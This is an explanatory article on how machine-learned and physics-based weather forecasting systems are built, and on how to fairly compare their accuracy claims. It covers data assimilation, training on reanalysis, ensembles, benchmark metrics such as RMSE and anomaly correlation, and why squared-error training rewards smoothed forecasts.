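# Machine-learned and physics-based weather forecasts: how to compare their accuracy, resolution and reliability

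## How physics-based and learned forecasts are made

A weather forecast estimates the future state of the atmosphere, meaning its temperature, wind, pressure and moisture at particular places and times. Since the 1960s, weather services have computed their forecasts with physics-based models, which are programs that solve the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid of points. Meteorologists call this numerical weather prediction, or NWP. A second method, the learned model, has spread quickly since 2022. A learned model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on decades of past weather until the formula can accurately estimate the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Learned models now match or beat physics-based ones on most average accuracy scores, but most global learned models run on coarser grids and often lose fine detail.

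The usual benchmark for both is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Studies usually cite HRES, the system's single high-resolution forecast. ECMWF stopped issuing HRES separately in May 2026 because it duplicated one of the IFS's set of forecasts, but the name appears often in the literature. ECMWF also runs a learned system, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside the IFS four times a day.

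### From observations to an analysis

A physics-based forecast starts with measurements from satellites, weather balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. *FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts their number in the tens of millions. Even so, most of the atmosphere goes unmeasured, and many of the measurements are indirect, since satellite instruments record radiation rather than temperature. The model needs a value for every variable at every grid point. Data assimilation estimates these values by combining the observations with a short forecast from the previous round, called the background. The result, called the analysis, is the best available estimate of the atmosphere at that moment.

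For example, suppose the background gives 10 °C at one location, with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer there reads 12 °C, with an error variance of 3 (the instrument may be accurate but stand in a sheltered spot that represents its surroundings poorly). The best combination weights each value by the inverse of its error variance. The thermometer therefore gets a quarter of the weight, and the analysis is 10.5 °C. Its error variance is 0.75, lower than that of either the background or the thermometer reading.

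ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does the same for the whole atmosphere and over a window of several hours. It searches for the state x at the start of the window that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = (x − b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − b) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(x))ᵀ Rᵢ⁻¹ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(x))

Here b is the background and B describes its expected errors; yᵢ are the observations at time i, and Rᵢ describes their errors. Hᵢ runs the model from x to time i and computes what the instruments would have measured then. The first term penalises departures from the background, and the second penalises a poor fit to the observations. The physics-based model therefore shapes the analysis as well as the forecast, and where observations are sparse, the analysis comes largely from the model.

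### Solving the equations step by step

Starting from the analysis, the model computes how fast each quantity is changing at each grid point, moves the whole state forward by a short time step, and repeats the process from the new state. The IFS has 137 atmospheric levels and uses steps of 9 minutes, according to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*. A forecast with a lead time (the interval between its start and the moment it is for) of ten days therefore takes 1,600 steps. Much longer steps would make the usual numerical schemes unstable.

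Some weather processes are too small for a model's grid to represent. A cell several kilometres wide cannot capture the separate updraughts of a thundercloud, so the model estimates their combined effect from the cell's average temperature, humidity and wind. This is called parameterisation, and models also need it for turbulence and cloud droplets. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (Shipway, Bain and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a known source of forecast error. A finer grid reduces the need for parameterisation, but halving the grid spacing takes roughly eight times the computing power, because the grid then has four times as many columns and the model must take twice as many time steps.

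### Learning the next state from past weather

A learned model needs a long, consistent record of past weather to train on. Old operational analyses are poorly suited to this because weather services keep changing their models. A reanalysis avoids this problem by running one fixed assimilation system over decades of archived observations. Nearly everyone uses ECMWF's ERA5, which goes back to 1940 at a resolution of about 30 km (ECMWF, *Reanalysis*). For ERA5, ECMWF runs a 4D-Var analysis every 12 hours and estimates the background errors from ten parallel runs (*Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations*, 2026).

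In training, the network receives two states from the record, six hours apart, and puts out an estimate of the state six hours later:

X(t + 6 h) = f(X(t), X(t − 6 h))

The training program compares that estimate with the ERA5 data for the later time, slightly changes the model's adjustable numbers to reduce the difference, and repeats the process for other dates. A small version of the learned model GraphCast has 36.7 million of these numbers, fitted to data from 1979 to 2015, according to *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). ECMWF trained the current ensemble version of AIFS for 300,000 steps on ERA5 data for 1979–2022, then for 7,900 more on its own recent operational analyses. The single-forecast version also has a training stage in which it forecasts up to 72 hours ahead from its own output, which penalises errors that build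 up from step to step.

The network forecasts six hours at a time. For a forecast starting at 00:00 on Monday, it takes the states for 18:00 on Sunday and 00:00 on Monday and predicts the state for 06:00 on Monday. The next pass takes the states for 00:00 and 06:00 and predicts the one for 12:00. A ten-day forecast takes 40 passes and a fifteen-day forecast takes 60. After the first two passes, the network works entirely from its own output, and any error in one pass carries into the next.

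ECMWF notes that the early learned models represented the atmosphere at about 13 levels, using only the basic variables (humidity, wind, temperature and geopotential, a measure of the height of a pressure level) and no explicit clouds. It was not obvious beforehand that such a reduced description would be enough for an accurate forecast.

### Single forecasts and ensembles

The steps described so far produce a single forecast. Relying on it is risky because the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow into large ones. If errors doubled every two days, for example, a starting error of 0.1 °C would reach 3.2 °C after ten days, and halving the starting error would delay this by only two days. Real errors grow at different rates for different sizes of weather system, and they level off once the forecast is no better than a guess based on the season. But the general pattern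 holds for both kinds of model, since neither is perfect or starts from a perfect analysis.

An ensemble shows this uncertainty through a set of forecasts for the same period, each a possible course of the weather. The IFS ensemble has about 50 members, which start from slightly different states. If 15 of 50 members forecast frost in a town on Thursday night, the raw forecast probability is 30%. The more closely the members agree, the more predictable the weather is likely to be. Learned ensembles can also vary their members by feeding random noise into the network, which developers train to produce a realistic range of outcomes instead of one best guess.

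These learned models recur in the comparisons. The first four began as makers of single forecasts, and GenCast and WeatherNext 2 make ensembles:

- Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, combines networks with time steps of between 1 and 24 hours.
- GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, passes information between points of a mesh over short and long links.
- FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, chains several networks together to reach 15 days.
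- Aurora, from Microsoft, has a version that runs on a 9 km grid.
- GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and refines it over many passes into a possible next state.
- WeatherNext 2, also from Google, injects noise into the network to make its members, as Rasp, Babenko and colleagues explain in *WeatherNext 3* (2026).
- AIFS comes in two forms, AIFS Single (operational since February 2025) and the ensemble AIFS ENS (since July 2025).

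### Running time and energy

According to ECMWF, a ten-day IFS forecast takes about 30 minutes on around 50 nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer, while a learned model takes a couple of minutes on one graphics processor. ECMWF estimates that the learned model uses roughly 1,000 times less energy. NVIDIA estimates that its FourCastNet model may use 12,000 times less energy than the IFS, but the magazine Eos, which reports this figure, warns that the comparison is imperfect.

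Part of the 1,000-fold saving comes from AIFS's coarser grid, which has a spacing of about 0.25°, compared with about 0.1° for the IFS. Computing rises eightfold each time the grid spacing is halved, so an IFS run at 0.25° would need about a sixteenth of the computing, and the saving would fall to roughly 60-fold. This is a rough estimate, but it shows how much a reported saving can depend on which model setups are compared.

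The factor of 1,000 also covers only the forecasting step, not training or the data assimilation that produces the starting state. Shipway and colleagues judge training costs to be significant, but substantially smaller than the ongoing cost of running a physics-based model. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* explains that AIFS ENS evaluates its network once per member and time step, while a diffusion model needs many evaluations, so AIFS ENS can require orders of magnitude less computation to run.

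### Where learned models depend on physics-based ones

Most learned models depend on physics-based systems for both their training data and the starting state of every forecast. *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes how AIFS ENS, for example, starts from the IFS's initial conditions, which ECMWF interpolates to the coarser grid. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) refers to a "hard dependency on 4D-Var". AIFS and the IFS are therefore not independent forecasting systems, and a test of one against the other compares two ways of forecasting from much the same analysis.

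A network that trains only on analyses will reproduce their errors, including the known biases in precipitation and surface temperature that Rasp and colleagues identify. Relying on analyses also introduces a delay. Global analyses appear every six hours, include observations from up to three hours after their nominal time, and take about three more hours to produce and publish, so the newest one available is always between 6 and 12 hours old.

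An unchanged learned model can get worse when the analysis it starts from changes, even if the new analysis is more accurate. In May 2026, ECMWF upgraded the IFS to cycle 50r1, whose data assimilation gave a more accurate analysis. According to slides from ECMWF (2026), the better starting conditions "significantly degraded AIFS", and the skill came back only after retraining on analyses from the new cycle. ECMWF therefore had to upgrade both systems on the same day. AIFS had probably fitted the quirks of the old analysis along with the weather. Forecast comparisons therefore need to specify the analysis version when they describe a learned model.

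### Forecasts that start from observations

The obvious alternative is to give the network the observations directly, which may improve forecasts a lot. Boucher and colleagues say that ERA5 assimilates less than 5% of the available observations. They also cite an estimate that better starting conditions could add four to five days of useful forecast, compared with one to two days from a better model.

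Google's WeatherNext 3, which runs operationally, still needs ECMWF's data, but it takes hourly satellite images as well as the analysis, so it can issue a new 15-day, 64-member ensemble every hour. In an example from Rasp and colleagues, the latest image at 14:00 UTC is from 13:00, but the latest analysis is from 06:00. The system therefore uses a two-hour HRES forecast from that analysis, valid at 08:00, and updates it with the images from 08:00 to 13:00.

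Other systems run without a physics-based analysis but still use ERA5 in training. *HealDA* (2026) describes a network that turns 24 hours of observations into a global analysis in under a second on one processor. FuXiWeather2 runs its own assimilation cycle, in which one network corrects a 6-hour forecast with new observations and a second makes the next forecast from the result. Xu and colleagues started it without an analysis, gave it ten days to settle, and then tested it over a year. Its forecasts beat HRES on 91% of the metrics they used.

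It is harder to leave physics-based data out of training as well. GraphDOP, an ECMWF prototype, takes in 12 hours of raw observations and learns to predict the observations of the next 12. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, in *AI-DOP*, compared it with the IFS at the same resolution for June 2022, checking both against measurements. North of the tropics, its error in temperature two metres above the ground started at 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the IFS, and stayed lower until day 4. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were equally accurate for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS was more accurate. These results cover only one summer month, and the winter errors were larger. ECMWF's latest system of this type has a two-day input window and first runs "warm-up" cycles to build a full picture of the atmosphere, according to *Why we should condition denoising diffusion generative models*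 (2026). OCELOT, a prototype at the US weather agency NOAA, forecasts only 12 hours ahead, and Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues (2026), in *OCELOT*, found it less accurate than the agency's physics-based global model.

FuXiWeather2's lead over the global observation-only prototypes suggests that training on ERA5 still helps a great deal, although the systems were tested too differently to rank strictly. The best evidence for doing without ERA5 comes from a regional system, Microsoft's ObsCast, which forecasts near-surface weather up to 18 hours ahead over the United States and Europe, where stations and radars are plentiful. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, against US station measurements, ObsCast had smaller errors than NOAA's 3 km physics-based model for most variables and lead times, though not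 for temperature beyond 14 hours. At longer lead times, ObsCast did clearly worse than the NOAA model along the Canadian border, where weather enters from outside its region and no global model supplies data on it.

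## Reading a claim that a learned model is more accurate

Developers tend to announce a learned model with a single number. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) reported in *GraphCast* that their model significantly beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 targets. When AIFS Single became operational on 25 February 2025, ECMWF (2025) announced "gains of up to 20%" over physics-based models. To interpret either number, a reader needs to know which score and baseline model the developers used, what data they treated as truth, and which test period, variables and lead times the number covers.

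### RMSE, anomaly correlation and skill score

Most accuracy claims use the root mean square error (RMSE). For one variable at one height and lead time, it is

RMSE = √( (1/N) Σ w (f − o)² )

Here f is the forecast at a grid point, o is the reference value treated as truth, and the sum runs over all N combinations of grid point and date. The weight w corrects for grid points being closer together near the poles. Squaring makes large errors count heavily. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 °C average 2 °C, but their RMSE is 2.4 °C.

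RMSE combines bias with random error. If a forecast is on average 1 °C too warm and its random errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C, its RMSE is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 °C. Users can subtract a steady bias, so part of a model's lead in RMSE may disappear once they correct both forecasts.

RMSE also varies a lot by region. In *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, Haiden (2026) gives the IFS's five-day error for temperature two metres above the ground as 2.7 °C in the US Midwest and 4.7 °C in Siberia. Temperatures vary only about 20% more in Siberia than in the Midwest, so most of the difference in error is because Siberia is harder to forecast. Regions with errors this large have a large influence on a global average.

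The anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) measures how well the forecast pattern of departures from normal matches the real one:

ACC = Σ w (f − c)(o − c) / √( Σ w (f − c)² × Σ w (o − c)² )

The new term, c, is the long-term average for that place and time of year. Evaluators calculate the ACC for each date and then average over dates. A perfect pattern of departures from c gives 1, and an unrelated one gives about 0. However, the ACC does not measure whether the forecast departures are the right size. If the forecast is for one town to be 2 °C warmer than normal and another 1 °C colder, and they turn out 4 °C warmer and 2 °C colder, the ACC is 1 even though the RMSE is 1.6 °C.

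A skill score expresses a model's error relative to a baseline:

skill score = 1 − RMSE(model) / RMSE(baseline)

An error of 1.8 °C against a baseline of 2.0 °C gives a skill score of 0.1, or a 10% improvement. Lam and colleagues use the opposite sign, so negative values in their charts mean GraphCast was more accurate.

### What GraphCast's 90% counts

A target is one combination of variable, height and lead time, such as the temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) five days ahead. Lam and colleagues scored five variables at 13 pressure levels and four more at or near the surface, or 69 combinations of variable and height. They scored each at 20 lead times, from 12 hours to ten days, which gives 1,380 targets. Over the test year, 2018, GraphCast had the lower RMSE on 90.3% of targets, and the difference was statistically significant on 89.9% of all targets.

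GraphCast's results on the 1,380 targets are correlated. A forecast that has a storm in the right place at day 5 will probably have it nearly right at day 5.5. It will probably also have the right winds, because winds follow differences in pressure, and the right values at neighbouring heights. All the targets also come from the same year of weather. Testing each target separately for significance does not remove these correlations. The 90% figure therefore shows how broad GraphCast's lead was, but the 1,240 targets behind it should not be counted as separate confirmations.

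GraphCast's failures were concentrated in the stratosphere. Its share of significant wins rises to 96.9% without the 50 hPa level, about 20 km up, and to 99.7% without the 100 hPa level as well. These percentages imply that GraphCast failed to win significantly on about 140 targets, with about 100 at 50 hPa, where it won almost none, and about 36 at 100 hPa.

The headline percentage depends on which levels the evaluators include. GraphCast also forecasts eight levels above 50 hPa, which the scorecard omits. If HRES had been more accurate at all eight, GraphCast's share would have fallen to about 57%. The omission was reasonable, since the scorecard's 13 levels are those of WeatherBench, a common benchmark, and few people need forecasts for such heights. Lam and colleagues also left out precipitation because of ERA5's biases, but many users care more about rain than about any variable on the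 scorecard.

A count of wins also treats a 1% lead the same as a 14% lead. The result for geopotential at 500 hPa, which describes the large weather systems about 5.5 km up, is more informative. GraphCast's RMSE there was roughly 7–14% lower than that of HRES. But GraphCast started from ERA5 and HRES from ECMWF's operational analysis, and each was scored against a different reference, so this was not yet a test under everyday forecasting conditions.

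### What "up to" hides

"Up to 20%" gives only the largest gain in a set. Gains of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20% fit that description, but they average 8%. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) reports that AIFS Single improved on the experimental version before it by around 4–6% overall and by up to 12% for precipitation at short lead times. "Up to 12%" would be true of the new version, but it is at least twice the overall gain.

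ECMWF's launch announcement does not specify the variable or lead time for its 20% figure. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports a more useful figure, which is that AIFS forecasts several days ahead typically have errors 5–15% smaller than those of their IFS counterparts.

### Converting an error reduction into lead time

Forecasters often express an improvement as time gained. Suppose the baseline has an error of 2.0 °C at day 5 and 2.4 °C at day 6. A learned model with a 10% smaller error at day 6 has an error of 2.16 °C. The baseline's error grows by 0.4 °C over that day, so it reaches 2.16 °C at day 5.4. The learned model's six-day forecast is therefore as good as the baseline's 5.4-day forecast, a gain of 0.6 days. As a rule of thumb,

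days gained ≈ reduction in error / daily growth of the baseline's error

The same percentage reduction in error gains more forecast time when errors grow slowly. If the baseline's error had grown by only 0.2 °C that day, the 10% reduction would have gained about 1.2 days. Errors level off late in a forecast, so a large gain in days at day 10 may reflect quite a small reduction in error. For precipitation, Haiden and Chevallier equate a 10% improvement with a gain of half a day to one day.

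Readers can also compare a learned model's gain with the rate at which physics-based forecasts have improved. According to Haiden, the IFS's temperature forecasts near the ground have improved by about 1% a year, and AIFS improves on their skill by 10–15%. At that rate, AIFS's lead equals more than a decade of physics-based development.

### Pangu-Weather under operational conditions

Pangu-Weather's developers started their model from ERA5, scored it against reanalysis and claimed it was more accurate than the IFS on many variables. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting*, Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues (2023) tested it at ECMWF in conditions much closer to daily forecasting. They started Pangu-Weather and the IFS from the same operational analysis and compared them for summer 2022 and winter 2022/23, which were not in Pangu-Weather's training data. They checked Northern Hemisphere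 forecasts of geopotential at 500 hPa and temperature at 850 hPa against the IFS analysis, and forecasts of temperature near the ground against European weather stations.

In the winter upper-air results, Pangu-Weather's RMSE was as good as that of the IFS beyond day 3. This was impressive for a model that needs so little computing power, but more modest than its developers' claim. However, Pangu-Weather's bias grew almost linearly with lead time, while that of the IFS levelled off. Pangu-Weather was also less accurate for geopotential at day 2, which the researchers traced to an error that developed quickly over the central Arctic. The test did not cover precipitation because Pangu-Weather does not forecast it.

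The two models also tended to have large errors on the same days. Their six-day forecast errors over Europe, measured daily that winter, had a correlation of 0.54, and both forecast 6 February very badly. A fair comparison therefore needs the same dates for both models, because either one can look more accurate when tested on a month that is easier to forecast.

The result is out of date because ECMWF has since improved the IFS. ECMWF's latest full evaluation, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025), found the IFS slightly more accurate than Pangu-Weather in the upper air.

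### How far AIFS Single leads the IFS

Moldovan and colleagues tested AIFS Single on all of 2023. It led the IFS by 12 to 24 hours in the medium range for Northern Hemisphere geopotential at 500 hPa and temperature at 850 hPa, scored by ACC against the IFS analysis. For daily precipitation, the lead was about a day when checked against weather stations using SEEPS, a score that measures how well forecasts separate dry days, light rain and heavier rain.

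Haiden and colleagues found that the learned models led by only about a third of a day in upper-air forecasts north of the tropics. AIFS Single and GraphCast scored almost the same as each other. The lead is probably smaller here partly because the IFS had improved in the meantime. An upgrade in November 2024 raised its medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent. Haiden and colleagues note that the gap tends to shrink unless developers retrain the learned models on newer analyses. The two figures also cover different periods and use different measures, so they do not show exactly how much the lead has shrunk.

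AIFS still has a substantial lead over the IFS for temperature. In slides from June 2026, Haiden reports a 10% smaller error for AIFS at 850 hPa five days ahead, in addition to the 10–15% gain near the ground. However, beating the IFS on temperature near the ground does not necessarily mean beating the best physics-based forecast. In a comparison of weather services for winter 2026, the German service generally led on this variable and ECMWF, which runs the IFS, was in the middle.

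Most of these scores also predate the upgrades of May 2026. Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) report in *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* that the new IFS cycle improved the single forecast of most surface variables by 1–4% in pre-release tests. ECMWF's evaluations now call this forecast IFS-CF instead of HRES.

### NOAA's learned global model

In December 2025, NOAA put its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS), into operation. AIGFS is a version of GraphCast that NOAA trained further, partly on its own analyses. *Development of Operational Verification Capability for the NOAA Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast* (Shi, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIGFS has a significantly higher anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) for geopotential height than NOAA's physics-based Global Forecast System (GFS), and a smaller temperature bias near the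 ground over the contiguous United States.

*GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives more detailed scores for an earlier version of the model, comparing it with the GFS on 730 start times in 2023. The model's RMSE for geopotential at 500 hPa was about 10% lower than the GFS's at day 10, but higher for the first two days.

The results for temperature near the ground depended on which dataset the forecasts were scored against. Scored against NOAA's analysis, the learned model had larger errors than the GFS for the first four to five days. When Tabas and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5, its errors were smaller than the GFS's after day 1. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, the agency changed the training method before launch to improve hurricane intensity forecasts, so the 2023 scores are only a rough guide to the operational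 model.

The GFS is also easier to beat than the IFS. Haiden and colleagues estimate that the IFS leads the other centres' physics-based models by about a third of a day, roughly the same as the learned models' lead over the IFS. A learned model that beats the GFS by that margin may therefore only match the IFS. Even equal accuracy would still be valuable, because AIGFS uses only about 0.3% of the computing resources of the GFS, according to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*.

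### Where physics-based single forecasts still lead

In a review of 73 studies, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, agree that learned models do well on headline scores, but the exceptions matter to anyone who depends on the forecasts concerned:

| Forecast | Model in the lead | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wind at 50 hPa | IFS over AIFS Single | Northern Hemisphere, 2023, against the IFS analysis (Moldovan and colleagues) |
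| More than 10 mm of rain in a day | IFS over AIFS Single | 2023, against weather stations (Moldovan and colleagues) |
| Temperature near the ground in mountainous areas | IFS over AIFS | Day 5, winter 2025, against weather stations (Haiden) |
| Wind, humidity and 500 hPa geopotential in the first two days | GFS over the forerunner of AIGFS | Global, 2023, against NOAA's analysis (Tabas and colleagues) |
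| Tropical cyclone intensity | IFS over AIFS | ECMWF's 2025 evaluation (Haiden and Chevallier) |

Some of these weaknesses come from training choices that developers can change. GraphCast's training gave levels at 50 hPa and above only 0.66% of the weight, so errors there had almost no effect on what the model learned. ECMWF set a minimum weight for high levels when it trained a new version of AIFS Single. That version overtook the IFS in accuracy for temperature at 100 hPa and came closer to it for wind at 50 hPa.

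AIFS Single was clearly better than the IFS at forecasting days with 1–10 mm of rain, but it forecast too few days with more than 10 mm. Moldovan and colleagues suggest that the likely causes are its coarser grid and training that minimises the squared error, which tends to smooth out the most intense rain.

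## Why average error rewards smooth forecasts

Squared error is lowest for the average of the outcomes still possible when the forecast starts. An average of many weather maps is smoother than any one of them, so training on squared error smooths out intense rain. RMSE comparisons favour smooth forecasts for the same reason.

### The conditional mean

Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall in one of two neighbouring grid cells, A or B, with an equal chance of each. The table adds up the squared errors in the two cells for three possible forecasts:

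| Forecast | Error if rain falls in A | Error if rain falls in B | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in A, none in B | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| No rain in either | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 mm in each | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Forecasting 5 mm in each cell gives the lowest expected error, even though neither cell ever gets 5 mm. The sharp forecast always predicts the right amount and puts it in the right cell half the time, but its expected error is no lower than that of a forecast of no rain.

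The same is true of any uncertain quantity. If Y is the outcome and m is its average given everything known at the start, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

E(Y − f)² = Var(Y) + (m − f)²

The forecast cannot change the variance of Y, so the error is lowest when f equals m, the conditional mean. This mean is less blurred when the information is better. If the chance of rain in cell A rises to 80%, the conditional mean is 8 mm in A and 2 mm in B. Forecasting these amounts gives an expected error of 32, still lower than the 40 for a forecast of 10 mm in A.

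Training on absolute error instead does not remove the problem, because the median minimizes expected absolute error. If rain will fall in one of three cells, each equally likely, then each cell has a two-in-three chance of staying dry. The median for every cell is therefore zero, so the best forecast by this score has no rain.

The conditional mean is the right forecast for some purposes. The operator of a reservoir that collects water from both cells A and B needs only the total, which is 10 mm. But someone preparing for a flood in cell A needs to know about the 50% chance of 10 mm there, which a forecast of 5 mm doesn't show.

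### The double penalty

A misplaced feature counts as two errors, one where it was forecast and one where it occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. To see how it depends on the size of the feature, take a wave A cos(ℓθ), where A is its height, θ is the angle around the globe and ℓ is the wavenumber, the number of waves that fit around the globe. A forecast has the right wave but shifts it by an angle Δθ. Averaged over a full wavelength, the square of each wave is A²/2, and the product of the two is (A²/2) cos(ℓΔθ). The mean squared error is therefore

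A²/2 + A²/2 − 2 × (A²/2) cos(ℓΔθ) = A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)]

A flat forecast, with no wave, has an error of A²/2. At a shift of a quarter of a wavelength, the cosine is zero and the misplaced wave has an error of A², twice that of the flat forecast.

*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare the errors caused by a 50 km shift in a convective system with wavenumber 200 and in a planetary wave with wavenumber 5. The convective system has a wavelength of about 200 km, so 50 km is a quarter of a wavelength and the error is about 1.0 A². The planetary wave has a wavelength of about 8,000 km, and its error is about 0.00077 A². The full formula therefore gives a ratio of about 1,300. Garg and colleagues give 1,600 because they use the small-shift approximation ½A²ℓ²Δθ², which is inaccurate for a shift of a quarter of a wavelength.

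The formula also shows that a flat forecast, which leaves the wave out, has a smaller error than a shifted wave once cos(ℓΔθ) falls below ½. This happens at a shift of one sixth of a wavelength, or about 33 km for the convective system and 1,300 km for the planetary wave. Garg and colleagues put the threshold at roughly half a wavelength, but at that shift the wave already has four times the error of the flat forecast. Training on squared error therefore rewards a network for suppressing small features quite early in a forecast, while it can keep the largest ones for many days.

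### How much damping lowers RMSE

Between a full-strength feature and none at all, a forecast can include a weakened version. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out the best strength. Suppose the real departures from normal have a standard deviation of 1, the forecast departures have a standard deviation of s, and the correlation between them is ρ. The mean squared error is then

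s² + 1 − 2sρ

RMSE is lowest when s, the forecast's variability as a fraction of the real variability, equals ρ, the correlation between the forecast and the real weather. A forecast with a correlation of 0.6 therefore has the lowest RMSE when it shows only 60% of the real variability. Damping it from full strength to 60% cuts its RMSE by 11%, from 0.89 to 0.80, although its pattern has not changed. At a correlation of 0.9, the best damping cuts RMSE by only 2.5%. Damping can therefore reduce RMSE more at longer lead times, when forecasts are less certain and correlations are lower.

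*Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (Bonavita and Geer, 2025) reports an anomaly correlation of around 0.6 for ECMWF's single ten-day forecast of 500 hPa geopotential north of the tropics. At that lead time, damping alone could produce a gain of about 11%, similar to GraphCast's 7–14% lead over HRES. GraphCast's lead did not necessarily come from damping. Subich and colleagues note that its developers also ran comparisons with optimal blurring to show that smoothing did not explain the model's skill.

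Learned models pick up this damping in training. Subich and colleagues tracked a 1° version of GraphCast as it learned to forecast temperature at 850 hPa. For features with a wavelength of about 400 km, the strength of the forecast closely followed its correlation with the truth. The network smoothed these features early on, then partly sharpened them as it got better at predicting them. When training extended to forecasts of up to 72 hours, the smoothing at longer lead times increased.

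The anomaly correlation coefficient does not depend on the overall size of a forecast's departures from climatology, but smoothing that mainly removes the least predictable features still raises the score. In Bonavita and Geer's ten-day example, averaging the ECMWF ensemble raised the anomaly correlation from around 0.6 to above 0.7.

### A mean against one possible outcome

Developers of physics-based models try to keep fronts and storms realistic at every lead time, so HRES shows one possible course of the weather. A machine-learned model trained on squared error instead produces a single forecast closer to the average of all possible courses. Comparing the two by RMSE therefore favours the learned forecast even if both models are equally good at predicting the atmosphere.

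This advantage has a limit. Far enough ahead, a realistic forecast and the real weather are like two independent random draws from the climate, each with variance σ². Their squared difference averages 2σ², while a forecast of the climate mean has a mean squared error of σ². The RMSE of a perfect single forecast therefore levels off at √2 times that of a perfect ensemble's mean, or about 41% higher. Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* that meteorologists have known this since the 1970s, but it still causes confusion in the literature on learned models.

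A simple precaution is to include the mean of the IFS ensemble in the comparison, because it is a physics-based estimate of the average of the possible outcomes. When Ben Bouallègue and colleagues tested Pangu-Weather, the ensemble mean had the lowest RMSE. They also compared forecast activity, which measures the size of a forecast's departures from normal. Pangu-Weather's activity was similar to that of the IFS for geopotential at 500 hPa and temperature at 850 hPa, so smoothing does not explain its good RMSE there. Learned models differ in how much they smooth, so reporting activity beside RMSE makes a comparison much easier to interpret.

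### Recalibrating both forecasts first

Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, agree that evaluators should normally choose a score in advance and let forecasters aim for it. They argue that this is unfair here because developers can train a learned model on the chosen score, whereas a physics-based model has no such training. Weather services also correct the output of physics-based models statistically before publishing it, while most comparisons use the raw output. Their alternative, the potential CRPS, gives both models the same correction:

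1. Take all of one model's forecasts for one variable, grid point and lead time, and pair each with the outcome.
2. Replace each forecast value with a probability distribution. Choose the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS, an error score for probability forecasts, on the condition that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution.
3. Average the CRPS of these distributions, then repeat the process for the other model. The lower average is better.

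Step 2 is isotonic (order-preserving) distributional regression. For example, suppose a model forecasts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 mm of rain on six different days, and more than 5 mm falls on the days with forecasts of 3, 5 and 6 mm. The method cannot give a 4 mm forecast a lower chance of more than 5 mm than a 3 mm forecast, so it pools those two days and gives each a 50% chance. The six probabilities are 0, 0, 50, 50, 100 and 100%. Repeating this for every other rainfall threshold gives a full distribution for each forecast. A model that damped its forecasts uniformly, for example by halving the rain forecast for each day, would put the days in the same order and receive the same score.

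Gneiting and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 simulated weather outcomes. They made several forecasts from the same information, including these three:

| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 3.52 |
| Conditional median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 3.52 |

The mean has the lowest RMSE and the median has the lowest absolute error. The 90th percentile scores poorly on both, but it does best on a score that penalises forecasts that are too low nine times as heavily as those that are too high. Only the potential CRPS is the same for all three.

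Gneiting and colleagues then compared real forecasts for 2020, starting GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES from the IFS analysis and scoring them against it. They tested surface pressure, temperature near the ground and wind speed at five lead times from one to ten days. GraphCast had the lowest potential CRPS in all 15 combinations of variable and lead time, so its advantage in this test does not depend on using squared error as the score. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES for pressure and wind, but not for temperature, where HRES was better. The method does not automatically favour learned models, since physics-based models were clearly ahead when they applied it to an older benchmark from 2020.

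The potential CRPS of HRES was close to the actual CRPS of the IFS ensemble across grid points, though somewhat too optimistic at day 1 and too pessimistic at days 7 and 10.

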